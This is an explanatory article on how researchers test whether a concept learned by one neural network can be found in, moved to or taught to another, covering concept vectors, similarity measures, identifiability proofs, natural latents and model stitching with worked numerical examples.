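# Testing whether a concept from one neural network can be taught to or recognized in another

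## Concepts inside a network and how to look for them in another

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. As it learns, it starts to sort its inputs in ways nobody specified. A program that learns to recognize animals in photographs may develop an internal signal for stripes, and one that learns chess may develop a signal for a kind of position that no chess book describes. Researchers call these internal signals concepts. Some match a human word well, some only roughly, and some may not match any word.

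If a concept has no name, it is hard to tell whether a researcher has found something real or only an oddity of one network. One way to find out is to test whether a second network can use the concept, respond to it or learn it. Researchers have run such tests since at least 2015 on image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models (programs that read and write text).

### Layers, activations and directions

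A network is made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and passes a new list to the next layer. A layer's activation is the list it produces for one input. In large networks, these lists contain thousands of numbers. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. If the activations of inputs that share some property all lie off to one side, the direction toward that side is a concept vector.

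The term "concept vector" goes back to Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find a vector for "striped", they collect photographs of striped things and random photographs, run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer. They then fit the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations, and the concept vector is perpendicular to that boundary. A simpler method is to subtract the average activation of inputs without the concept from the average activation of inputs with it.

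Here is the simpler recipe with invented numbers, for a layer that produces only three. Suppose striped photographs average (3, 1, 2) and other photographs average (1, 1, 1). The concept vector is the difference, (2, 0, 1). To score a new photograph, multiply its activation by the vector, number by number, and add up the results:

- A photograph with activation (3, 5, 2) scores 2×3 + 0×5 + 1×2 = 8.
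- A photograph with activation (1, 6, 0) scores 2×1 + 0×6 + 1×0 = 2.

The two group averages score 8 and 3, so a sensible cutoff is halfway between them, at 5.5. By this cutoff, the first photograph counts as striped and the second does not. The middle number is large for both photographs but doesn't affect the score, because the vector has a zero there. A direction used to detect a concept in this way is called a probe.

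The vector can also be used for steering, which means adding it to an activation. The plain photograph's (1, 6, 0) becomes (3, 6, 1), which scores 7 and now counts as striped. The addition would raise the score in any network, so the rise doesn't show that this network uses the concept. The evidence comes from how the later layers respond. If the network becomes more likely to answer "zebra", the direction has some influence on its behaviour. A probe can't establish this, because information may be present in an activation without affecting the output. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested for this influence in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. When they strengthened the vectors for known chess themes, the program solved more puzzles on those themes.

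Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger network, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write short stories about characters who feel it. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The resulting vectors worked as probes. In an example from Anthropic's article for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a user mentions having taken some Tylenol, and the reading on the "afraid" vector rises as the dose becomes dangerous. The vectors also worked for steering. The team had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed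 an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the vectors whose readings correlated with high scores also tended to raise scores in steering (a correlation of 0.85).

A direction can therefore work for both reading and steering, but it isn't necessarily the best one for both, as the toy example shows. Suppose the three numbers vary independently within each group of photographs, and the first has a variance of 4 while the third has a variance of 1. A good probe should give more weight to numbers that vary less, so it divides each part of the difference by that number's variance, which gives (2/4, 0, 1/1), or (0.5, 0, 1). The third number now has the most weight, whereas the first had the most in the plain difference.

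*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares a range of directions proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference of averages, Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for variation within the groups, and a very large λ gives back the plain difference. Sadeghi and Becker tested these directions on truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, setting the strength so that every direction disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was. Asking whether a second network "has" a concept therefore involves two questions, how easily the concept can be read there and how easily it can be changed, and the answers may differ.

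A failed search is also weaker evidence of a concept's absence than it may seem. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts can seem impossible to steer until a slight change is made to which words and parts of the network the activations are taken from. A concept may also be present without lying along a single direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes such cases, in which the simple difference of averages fails even though the network contains the information in a more tangled form.

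### What counts as a concept

A direction is only a way of representing a concept. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define the concept itself as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that it is useful for solving some task, and "unit" means that it is minimal, containing nothing irrelevant. In their example, someone who has grasped what a beak is can pick out beaks on birds. To make the definition testable, they require that a concept transfer to another agent, human or machine, and help that agent with a task.

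Transfer is then part of the definition of a concept as well as evidence for one. A drawback is that a network might contain something useful to itself that no other learner could pick up, and the definition would exclude it.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, define a machine concept much more broadly, as any property whose value, for a given input or input-output pair, depends on some function of the machine. "The machine refuses to answer" qualifies, and so does "neuron 1383 fires", whether or not that neuron is useful. The advantage of this definition is that a learner's grasp of a concept can be checked against the machine. One can show the learner new inputs, ask for the value of the property and compare the guesses with what the machine computes. Tests between networks mostly need the narrower definition,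 though, because the usual sign that a second network has gained something is better performance on a task.

### What machines know and people do not

Several of these papers use a diagram that they credit to *Beyond interpretability*, Been Kim's 2022 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR. It has two overlapping circles, H for what people know and M for what machines know, where "know" covers both concepts and the abilities that depend on them. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know, H−M is what only people know, and M−H is what only machines know.

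Chess provides evidence that humans and machines share some concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the program's activations, although it was trained without human games. The usual example of a concept that only machines have comes from Go. AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised both Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game.

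But superhuman play doesn't by itself show that M−H contains any concepts. As Schut and colleagues point out, a machine may win through sheer computing power, or through new ways of reasoning over things people already know. They looked for more direct evidence by running 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, along with positions from grandmasters' games. The raw inputs in the two sets varied along almost the same number of independent dimensions (728 and 730). At a late layer, AlphaZero's positions spread over 8,269 dimensions and the human ones over 7,857. I think this is suggestive at most, because the number of dimensions is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts, and the gap is about 5 percent.

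The edges of the circles are also blurry. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even the concepts in the overlap would differ between people and machines on careful inspection. They also expect the gap to widen as machines improve, since a superhuman machine can by definition do things that people don't yet know how to do. They argue for this without measuring it, and the argument has the same difficulty about where the extra ability comes from.

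### Checking a concept that has no name

People can check a probe for stripes by labeling new photographs and counting how often the probe agrees with them, but nobody can supply labels for a concept in the machine-only region. Finding a vector does not prove that the network has the concept, because the method always returns one, even for a random set of images, as Kim's 2017 paper warned. The paper's remedy was to repeat the fit, typically 500 times with different random photographs for contrast, and to keep only concepts whose effect on the network's output stayed consistent. This filters out flukes, but somebody still has to choose the examples of the concept.

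Describing the concept in words can also mislead, because any description has to use existing words and so will make the concept sound familiar. People also tend to find what they hope to find. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Because of the label, people may assume that the unit matches the human idea of sentiment, when it may differ in systematic ways.

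The direct test would be whether people can learn the concept, but this is slow. Kim and colleagues describe human evaluation as expensive and hard to replicate, and suggest using language models in place of people while a method is still being developed. With a second network as the learner, researchers can pick one that measurably lacks the concept, teach it, and inspect every activation before and after. They can also go back to the copy saved before the lesson and teach it again with different material, which they can't do with a person.

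The main tests differ in how much they leave alone:

| Test | What stays fixed | What training changes | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange a layer | Both networks | A small "stitching layer" that joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other | The joined network does the task almost as well as the original |
| Compare by shared examples | Both networks, and a set of inputs ("anchors") that both process | Nothing, in the basic version | A new input has the same pattern of similarities to the anchors in both networks |
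| Move a direction | Both models and the concept vector | A linear map between the two activation spaces | The moved vector still works in the second model, as a probe or for steering |
| Show the inputs to another network | Both networks | Nothing in either network; researchers choose or adjust the inputs with the help of the first | The second network responds to the inputs as the first did |
| Teach a student | The teacher network and its examples of the concept | The student network's weights | The student improves on unseen examples, and by more than random lessons would explain |

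The third column deserves the most suspicion, because whatever researchers train might produce a positive result by itself. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) keep their stitching layer simple because a powerful one could learn to turn any activations into any others. Teaching a student network changes far more than training a stitching layer does, so Schut and colleagues, who used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions.

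None of the five tests involves a person, so passing them all doesn't show whether a concept would mean anything to people. The concept may reflect something in the task itself that any capable learner, including a person, could pick up. Or the two networks may share it only because they have similar designs or training data, and it may mean nothing to anyone else. Schut and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that teaching another AI "may be inherently different from teaching humans", and they went on to test their chess concepts on four grandmasters.

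A small, informal experiment shows that the second possibility is plausible. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word for the language model Gemma so that it gave a single-sentence answer when asked for an answer of that kind. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, one of its suggestions was "lack". They then asked in plain English for "a lack answer", without using the new word, and Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to a different model, Gemini, cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a synonym for brevity that machines share but humans do not, though they relied on their own sense of the English word for the claim about humans. Both models also come from Google, so the match may partly reflect a common background.

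## What would make two concepts the same

A researcher who finds a concept vector in one network may want to know whether a second network has the same concept. Comparing the two networks' activations number by number isn't enough to tell, because networks can behave identically even when their internal values are quite different.

### Why raw activations cannot be compared

Take a layer with two units (a unit is the part of a layer that produces one number). Suppose the next layer multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by 5, then adds the results. An input with activation (3, 1) gives an output of 11. Each change below alters the activation, and a matching change to the next layer's weights cancels it:

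| Change to the layer | Activation | Next layer's weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (2, 5) | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| Swap the two units | (1, 3) | (5, 2) | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Rotate by a quarter turn | (−1, 3) | (−5, 2) | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Double the first number, halve the second | (6, 0.5) | (1, 10) | 6 + 5 = 11 |

The four versions also give matching outputs for every other input, so nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) uses the swap to explain why a network's behaviour doesn't determine its weights. Swapping units works in any ordinary layer. Rotation works only if nothing acts on each unit separately between the two sets of weights. Many networks do have such a step, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

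A useful comparison has to ignore some of these changes, and researchers disagree about which. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list six families of changes that a measure may ignore, from reordering the units to any reversible linear map combined with a shift. The choice matters because stretching, unlike swaps and rotations, changes the distances between inputs. If we add two more inputs to the example, with activations (1, 2) and (3, 3), the first input is about equally far from both, at distances of 2.24 and 2. After the stretch in the last row, the distances are 4.03 and 1, so the first input looks much more like one neighbour than the other, even though the stretch leaves the outputs unchanged.

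Canonical correlation analysis ignores stretching. It finds the linear maps that make two sets of activations correlate as strongly as possible, and researchers usually report the average correlation. Centered kernel alignment, in its linear form, ignores rotations and uniform enlargement but not uneven stretching. It first subtracts each unit's average over the inputs. For every pair of inputs i and j, it then multiplies their two activations number by number and adds up the results, which gives K<sub>ij</sub> in one network and L<sub>ij</sub> in the other. The score is

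ΣK<sub>ij</sub>L<sub>ij</sub> / √(ΣK<sub>ij</sub>² × ΣL<sub>ij</sub>²),

which runs from 0 to 1. For the three inputs above, the swapped and rotated versions score 1 against the original, and the stretched version scores 0.83.

Canonical correlation gives the stretched version a perfect 1, but with three inputs and two units it would give almost any pair of networks the same score. Klabunde and colleagues relay earlier critics' more general objection that a measure unaffected by any linear map can hardly distinguish networks when a layer has more units than there are test inputs.

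### Four standards of sameness

The claim that two networks share a concept of stripes could mean at least four things:

- The concepts pick out the same inputs, so that probes in both networks respond to the same photographs.
- They stand in the same relations to other concepts. In both networks, for example, "striped" is closer to "spotted" than to "shiny".
- They play the same causal role, so that strengthening either one makes its network more likely to answer "zebra".
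- Learners can acquire them from the same examples.

Two concepts can be the same by one standard and different by another. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct two networks that pick out the same inputs but arrange them differently. Each network has a vector for every label, and an image gets the label whose vector best matches its activation. The vectors are like the spokes of a wheel, with each image lying near the spoke for its label. The second network has the same spokes, but the labels are shuffled among them and the images move with their labels, so both networks choose the same label for every image. Their outputs differ only in how they divide the small probability left for the other labels, and longer spokes make that probability smaller. As the team lengthened the spokes from 3 to 18, the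 difference between the networks' outputs, measured as KL divergence, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between their activations never rose above 0.001.

The team found something similar in networks they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network placed trucks between automobiles and ships, while another placed them between automobiles and horses. The two had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean correlation of only 0.55. This pair is weaker evidence than the constructed one because the two networks' outputs still differed considerably, with a divergence of about 1.1, and because the team had restricted the compared layer to two numbers, which leaves each class room for only a few neighbours.

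Two concepts can also pick out the same inputs but have different causal roles. For example, probes may detect stripes equally well in two networks when only one of them uses stripes to compute its output.

Two learners can also study the same examples and learn different concepts. If every striped thing in a lesson is a zebra, one student may learn "striped" and another "black-and-white animal". Both will pass a test of zebras and brown horses, and only a test with something like a tiger or a panda will reveal the difference. Still, learning from very few examples suggests that the learner already had something close to the concept. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes this point about babies, who can learn a word from a handful of examples and so must do nearly all the work of narrowing down what it could refer to before they hear it.

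### The dispute over meaning as position

Philosophers argued about the second standard, sameness of relations, well before today's networks existed. Paul Churchland proposed that a concept's meaning is its position in a space of activations, so nearby positions have similar meanings. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, credit this view with explaining why people largely agree about which things are similar, and why they recognize a word faster after seeing a related one. In Churchland's illustration, each face has a position in a three-dimensional space whose dimensions are features such as the width of the nose, though he thought the real space probably has at least twenty dimensions.

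Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that positions are comparable only within a single space. Two people have the same space only if its dimensions mean the same to both of them, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) gives the example of two people thinking about Nebraska. One believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara, so the first person's space has a dimension that the second person's lacks. Fodor and Lepore argue that the geometry can't determine how similar the two people's concepts of Nebraska are, because it doesn't define similarity between spaces with different dimensions.

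Laakso and Cottrell compare networks by the distances between activations rather than by their dimensions. For each network, they measure the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives m(m − 1)/2 distances for m inputs. They then correlate one network's distances with the other's. This works even if the networks have different numbers of units, and it doesn't require knowing what any unit represents.

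Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Different networks received the samples in different codes, which they liken to the sense organs of different species. Three of the codes represented the light measured at 12 wavelengths. The fourth contained only the digits of a sample's position in a list sorted by colour. Among networks that used the same code but started from different random weights, the distances correlated at more than 0.87. Between networks with different light-based codes, they correlated at more than 0.8. In a second experiment, the middle layer had 3 to 10 units, and the distances in networks that used the same code correlated at 0.93 on average, so the number of dimensions hardly mattered.

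The agreement between "species" is less impressive than it looks, because two of the light-based codes were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the third correlated with both at about 0.6. The list-position code was the only really different one, and networks that used it correlated with the others at only about 0.3 in the second experiment. Laakso and Cottrell think this is probably because of shorter training. All the networks also learned the same five labels. A network that clusters each colour tightly will have short distances within colours and long ones between them, and that alone raises the correlation.

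Churchland called the method a decisive answer to the objection. Fodor and Lepore replied that the objection was about dimensions of meaning, whereas the dimensions in Laakso and Cottrell's spaces are network units. They argued that matching patterns of activity don't by themselves imply matching thoughts. They imagined two people who place rocks at the same point on three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. The second person also has a dimension for how animate things are, and thinks rocks are livelier than turtles. The two agree about rocks on every dimension they share, yet they hardly seem to have the same concept of a rock.

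This example works well against comparing only the shared dimensions, which is what Fodor and Lepore take Churchland to propose, but less well against correlating distances. Believing that rocks are animate should change how far rocks are from turtles and from bricks, so the correlation would fall if the test included turtles and bricks. The result therefore depends on which inputs the researcher chooses. Fodor and Lepore have a stronger objection when they ask why distances between activations should track meaning at all. Laakso and Cottrell adopt that assumption from Churchland and support it with the psychological findings mentioned above, which other accounts of meaning might also explain.

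Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity can replace sameness. A landscape with a hungry tiger may be very similar to one without, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone there. Any two things are similar in some respect, and a single similarity score doesn't show which one it measures.

Neuroscientists face a related problem when they compare brains with computer models, because they don't know which unit corresponds to which recording channel. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) addresses this by comparing how each system relates the same stimuli to one another. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that researchers who use this method can draw wrong conclusions about mechanism, since two systems can relate stimuli in the same way without their representations playing the same causal role. Such errors may explain some contradictory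 findings about how closely networks resemble primate vision.

### Matching concepts by their relations alone

Laakso and Cottrell knew which points to pair because the same colour sample produced both. Without such labels, one would have to find the pairing from the relations within each system. In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) describe ABSURDIST, a program that tries to do this. Given only the similarities between concepts inside each system, it searches for the pairing that best lines them up. Their simulations show that these similarities can be enough to find a translation.

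The distances between concepts can't always tell us which concepts match. Suppose two people each have the concepts "cold", "warm" and "hot", and we know only the distances between them. If cold is 2 from warm, warm is 1 from hot, and cold is 3 from hot, only one pairing preserves all the distances. But if warm is halfway between the other two, at 1 from each, pairing each person's "hot" with the other's "cold" preserves the distances just as well as the correct pairing does. Measuring more distances between these concepts wouldn't help, because the two pairings agree on every distance. Any system with this kind of symmetry has the same problem, and near-symmetry causes trouble when the measurements are noisy.

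When two ways of matching people's concepts fit equally well, one outside fact is enough to choose between them, such as which concept each person applies to a flame. Goldstone and Rogosky found that internal relations and links to the outside world work better together than separately. Relative representations build in such links by describing every input by its similarity to examples given to both networks.

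### When identical behaviour guarantees a translation

Roeder and colleagues prove that if two networks of one common type behave identically, their activations match up to a linear map. Networks of this type, which include standard image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2, give an output y for an input x a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). The activation f(x) is a list of M numbers from the last layer before the output, and g(y) is a list of M numbers representing the output, such as a possible next word. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

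Suppose that two such networks, with functions f, g and f′, g′, give every output the same probability on every input. The proof then has three steps:

1. For any two outputs a and b, both networks have the same ratio of probabilities.
2. The logarithm of that ratio is f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)), so f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)).
3. M different pairs of outputs give M such equations. If the difference vectors are linearly independent in both networks, one can solve for f′(x) and get f′(x) = Tf(x), where T is a reversible matrix that is the same for every input.

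The independence requirement, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition, needs at least M + 1 possible outputs. Language models easily have this many. GPT-2, for example, can output any of roughly 50,000 word pieces, far more than the number of units in its layers.

Every linear probe on one network's last layer therefore has an exact counterpart in the other. The matrix T may stretch the space, so distances between inputs may differ between the two networks.

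Real networks never behave exactly alike, and the theorem covers only the last layer. Roeder and colleagues therefore tested how closely real networks follow the theory. In four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers correlated with one another more strongly than three earlier layers did. In small image networks, the correlation grew with more training, more data and more units.

But nearly identical behaviour doesn't guarantee similar last-layer activations, as Nielsen and colleagues' shuffled spokes show. The proof depends on logarithms of probabilities, which differ greatly between one in a thousand and one in a million. That difference barely affects the usual measures of behaviour. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance based on log-probabilities and prove that networks close by this measure have similar last-layer activations. Their CIFAR-10 networks weren't close enough for the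 guarantee to apply. On artificial data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar activations.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to earlier layers. If every training run produces a network with the same outputs, and the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then the earlier layer's activations must match across runs, up to rotation, reflection and shift, within an error proportional to √(2L + L²). This error shrinks slowly as L falls, since cutting L from 0.1 to 0.01 only reduces the square root from 0.46 to 0.14. L is also hard to measure in practice.

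Nelson and colleagues distinguish between activations that come out the same in every training run and activations that match the real causes behind the data. Proving that they match the real causes takes further assumptions about how the data arose. A concept that appears in every copy of a network could still be an artefact of the training method.

Whether two networks share a concept also depends on the structure of their internal models. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies abstract machines that predict an environment by moving between hidden states. One machine may use two states to produce the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and another may use four. In this case each state of the larger machine maps onto a state of the smaller, but Cifuentes proves that some behaviours have implementations with no such correspondence, even an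 approximate one. If the hidden states combine linearly, then under mild conditions the smallest machines for nearly equal behaviours do correspond, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. Cifuentes offers this as partial support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that different networks converge on a shared model of reality, though the support depends on real networks containing machines of this kind.

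### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell start from the world instead of a network's design. They imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who each explain their observations with hidden variables, or "latents". They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

Their standard example is a container of gas whose temperature has settled. Alice and Bob both observe two separate chunks of the gas, and the theorem needs three conditions:

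- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two chunks.
- Each one's latent accounts for everything the chunks have in common. Once the latent is known, learning about one chunk gives no further information about the other.
- Alice could work out her latent from either chunk alone.

Temperature meets the conditions on Alice's latent, at least approximately, because the chunks have nothing else in common and measuring either one reveals the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. The theorem holds because Bob's latent accounts for everything the chunks have in common. Both chunks contain the temperature, so Bob's latent must determine it.

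The converse also holds, so only natural latents carry this guarantee. Bob could use a complete record of either chunk as his latent, since either accounts for everything the chunks share. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each chunk alone must determine it.

The results still hold approximately when there are small errors. In one example, a person flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always reveals which side came up more often in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, where 1 bit would be a pure guess. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias must then leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first batch.

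The guarantee covers only sets of observations that have a natural latent, and not all of them do. It also applies to ideal reasoners who make the same predictions, so extending it to trained networks requires further argument. Finally, it doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be. For example, if Bob's latent is a complete record of one chunk, including the speed of every molecule, the temperature is a function of that latent, but Alice would need a lot of calculation to work it out.

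## Exchanging layers between networks: model stitching

Two networks can arrange the same information differently, so the early layers of one rarely work with the late layers of the other. Model stitching trains a small layer between them to convert the first network's activations into a form the second can use. If the joined network does its task well, the two networks may have learned much the same things, although later experiments have found several other reasons it can succeed.

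### The procedure

Call the network that supplies the early layers A, or the sender, and the network that supplies the late layers B, or the receiver.

1. Train both networks, then freeze them so that none of their weights can change.
2. Cut both at some layer. Keep A's layers up to the cut and B's layers after it.
3. Join the two halves with a stitching layer, which is usually linear. Many image networks keep a separate list of numbers for each patch of the picture. There, the stitching layer applies the same map to every patch, so it can't move information from one patch to another.
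4. Train only the stitching layer, usually on B's task and with the correct labels.
5. Test the joined network on new inputs and compare its errors with those of B alone.

Bansal and colleagues call the difference in step 5 the stitching penalty:

penalty = min<sub>s</sub> E(B<sub>late</sub> ∘ s ∘ A<sub>early</sub>) − E(B)

E is the error rate, s is the stitching layer, and ∘ joins parts of a network, with the rightmost part running first. The minimum is over all stitching layers of the permitted kind, though in practice researchers use the one they get from training.

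In a hypothetical example, B alone classifies 94% of test images correctly, and the cut is at a late layer.

| Source of the early layers | Accuracy after stitching | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A network trained like B | 92.5% | 7.5 − 6 = 1.5 points |
| A network trained on more images | 95% | 5 − 6 = −1 point |
| An untrained network | 40% | 60 − 6 = 54 points |

A negative penalty means the borrowed layers work better in B than B's own. The untrained network is a control. If the stitching layer could make useful activations out of anything, the untrained network would do well too, so the gap between 1.5 and 54 points must come from what the trained network learned.

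If the researcher instead cut after the first layer, and the untrained network's penalty there were only 2 points, a penalty of 1.5 for the trained network would show very little. Bansal and colleagues found that their untrained networks did have high penalties at late layers but low ones at early layers. When they retrained all the layers after the cut instead of adding a stitching layer, an untrained network could do as well as a trained one, which is why the procedure allows so little training.

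### What the first studies found

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. According to Bansal and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi showed that some early layers of a network trained to recognize places were compatible with AlexNet, an object-recognition network. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues report in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) that many of these stitched networks, or "Franken-CNNs", were nearly as accurate as the original networks.

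In 2021, Bansal and colleagues used stitching to compare two views of what training does. In the "snowflakes" view, every network arrives at its own internal solution. In the "Anna Karenina" view, named after the novel's opening line about happy families, all successful networks end up alike inside. Their results favoured the second view. Networks that differed only in their initialization had penalties of at most about 3 points, wherever the cut was. When they stitched networks that had learned their features from unlabeled images into a network trained on labels, the penalty stayed within about 5 points. For one such pair, centered kernel alignment varied between 0.35 and 0.9 from layer to layer, so the two similarity measures gave quite different results.

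Stitching can also show that one network's layers are better than another's, which a symmetric score cannot do. When Bansal and colleagues stitched early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images into one trained on 10,000, the second network improved. Even in a network trained only to separate animals from objects, about the first half of the layers worked as well as those of a network trained on all ten classes.

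Csiszárik and colleagues independently studied the same question and reached similar conclusions. They used image networks of three designs and stitched together pairs that had the same design but different initializations. The worst result came from cutting one design after its first layer, and even then the stitched network reached 80% of B's accuracy. Wider networks stitched more successfully than narrow ones.

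These findings invite a simple argument: the stitched network works, so A and B represent the same information. For that to follow, three things need to be true:

- The stitching layer only converts activations from one form to another.
- B's late layers receive activations like the ones they receive in B itself.
- Activations that work equally well in B's late layers contain the same information about the input.

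There are experimental counterexamples to each of them.

### The stitching layer can do more than convert

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained a network on handwritten digits, cut it and rejoined the parts with a stitching layer. They trained this layer with every label moved up by one, so that the right answer for a picture of a 7 was "8". The stitched network gave the shifted answers about as accurately as the original had given the true ones, especially at later cuts. The stitching layer had therefore learned to change the answers as well as convert activations.

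A small example shows how easily a linear map can do this. Suppose A's activations cluster around (1, 0) for pictures of a 3 and around (0, 1) for pictures of a 7. B's late layers output "3" for the activation (2, 5) and "7" for (4, 1). The map that turns (x, y) into (2x + 4y, 5x + y) sends each cluster to the activation for the correct digit. The map that turns (x, y) into (4x + 2y, x + 5y) is no more complicated, but it swaps the two, so B labels the 3s as 7s and the 7s as 3s. Training will find whichever map fits the labels used.

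The stitching layer can also improve a network by adapting it to a new task. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched large image networks that differ in both training data and training method, including DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and SigLIP 2, which learned from images with text. They tested the stitched networks on classifying satellite photographs, a task neither original network was specifically trained for. To see how much the stitching layer contributed by itself, they also inserted it into a single network, a control they call self-stitching.

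SigLIP 2 reached 53.5% with only a linear classifier added and 68.9% with a stitching layer inserted near its end. Replacing its early layers with DINOv2's raised the figure to 71.8%. The usual comparison, with SigLIP 2 alone, would suggest that stitching in DINOv2 adds about 18 points, but 15 of those points appear without it. The control is especially important here because the stitching layer was a small nonlinear network, which can do more than a linear map.

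The remaining 3 points suggest that DINOv2's early layers supply something SigLIP 2's late layers can use. Mai and colleagues also trained stitching layers without labels, on 1.1 million general images. These layers worked nearly as well on the satellite images as layers trained on such images (53.8% against 54.7% with DINOv2 as the sender). So the conversion doesn't depend entirely on the test task, even if task training accounts for much of the improvement.

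### Late layers can work with abnormal activations

Successful stitching does not show that two layers do the same job. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small image networks, each with 10 to 18 layers, at every combination of blocks (short groups of layers). A block from the sender worked in place of almost any earlier block in the receiver, with accuracy near 90%, even when the two were far apart. An early block did not work in place of a much later one.

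Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. Late layers may keep enough information for the task, since the stitching layer has to pass on little more than the class of the image. Or the stitching layer may produce activations unlike any B normally produces that happen to lead to the right answer. They tested the second explanation by measuring how far the stitched activations were from B's own, but the differences weren't large or consistent enough to confirm or rule it out.

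Balogh and Jelasity found better evidence in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2025). For each layer, they trained a detector to tell the activations of ordinary test images from those of unrelated images, then ran it on stitched activations. In one network with eight blocks, they fed a later block's output through a stitching layer and back into the network as if it had come from block 1. When the output came from any of blocks 3 to 8, the stitched network kept at least 97% of the original accuracy, but the detector perfectly separated the stitched activations from block 1's normal ones (a score of 1.00, where 0.5 is chance).

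They also checked whether each layer was more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network, which seems like a minimum requirement for a similarity measure. When they judged similarity by stitched accuracy, this was true for only 64% of layers in one type of network and 24% in vision transformers, a newer type. I'd put less weight on these percentages than on the detector results because many of the accuracies were close to 100%, so tiny differences may have decided which layer counted as the most similar.

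### Different information can serve the same late layers

The most serious counterexamples concern what the activations contain. Smith and colleagues built variants of the handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In one variant, each digit always had its own colour, so either shape or colour was enough to identify it. They trained one network to classify by shape while the colours varied at random, and another on plain patches of colour without digits. They then stitched the colour network into the shape network, using images in which shape and colour agreed. The stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

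This doesn't quite show that the stitched network used colour information, because a network that never learned to use shape may still pass shape information along, much as untrained early layers do. To remove the shapes, Smith and colleagues stitched the colour network into one trained on grey digits, and both trained and tested the stitching layer on plain colours. The digit network alone scored 99.0% on digits. The stitched network scored 100% on colours, wherever the cut was.

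They then removed the sender entirely. They drew ten random lists of numbers, one for each class, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. This clustered noise worked as well as real activations when fed through a stitching layer into a digit network. It worked because, as in the two-cluster example, a linear map can send each cluster to a place where B gives the required answer.

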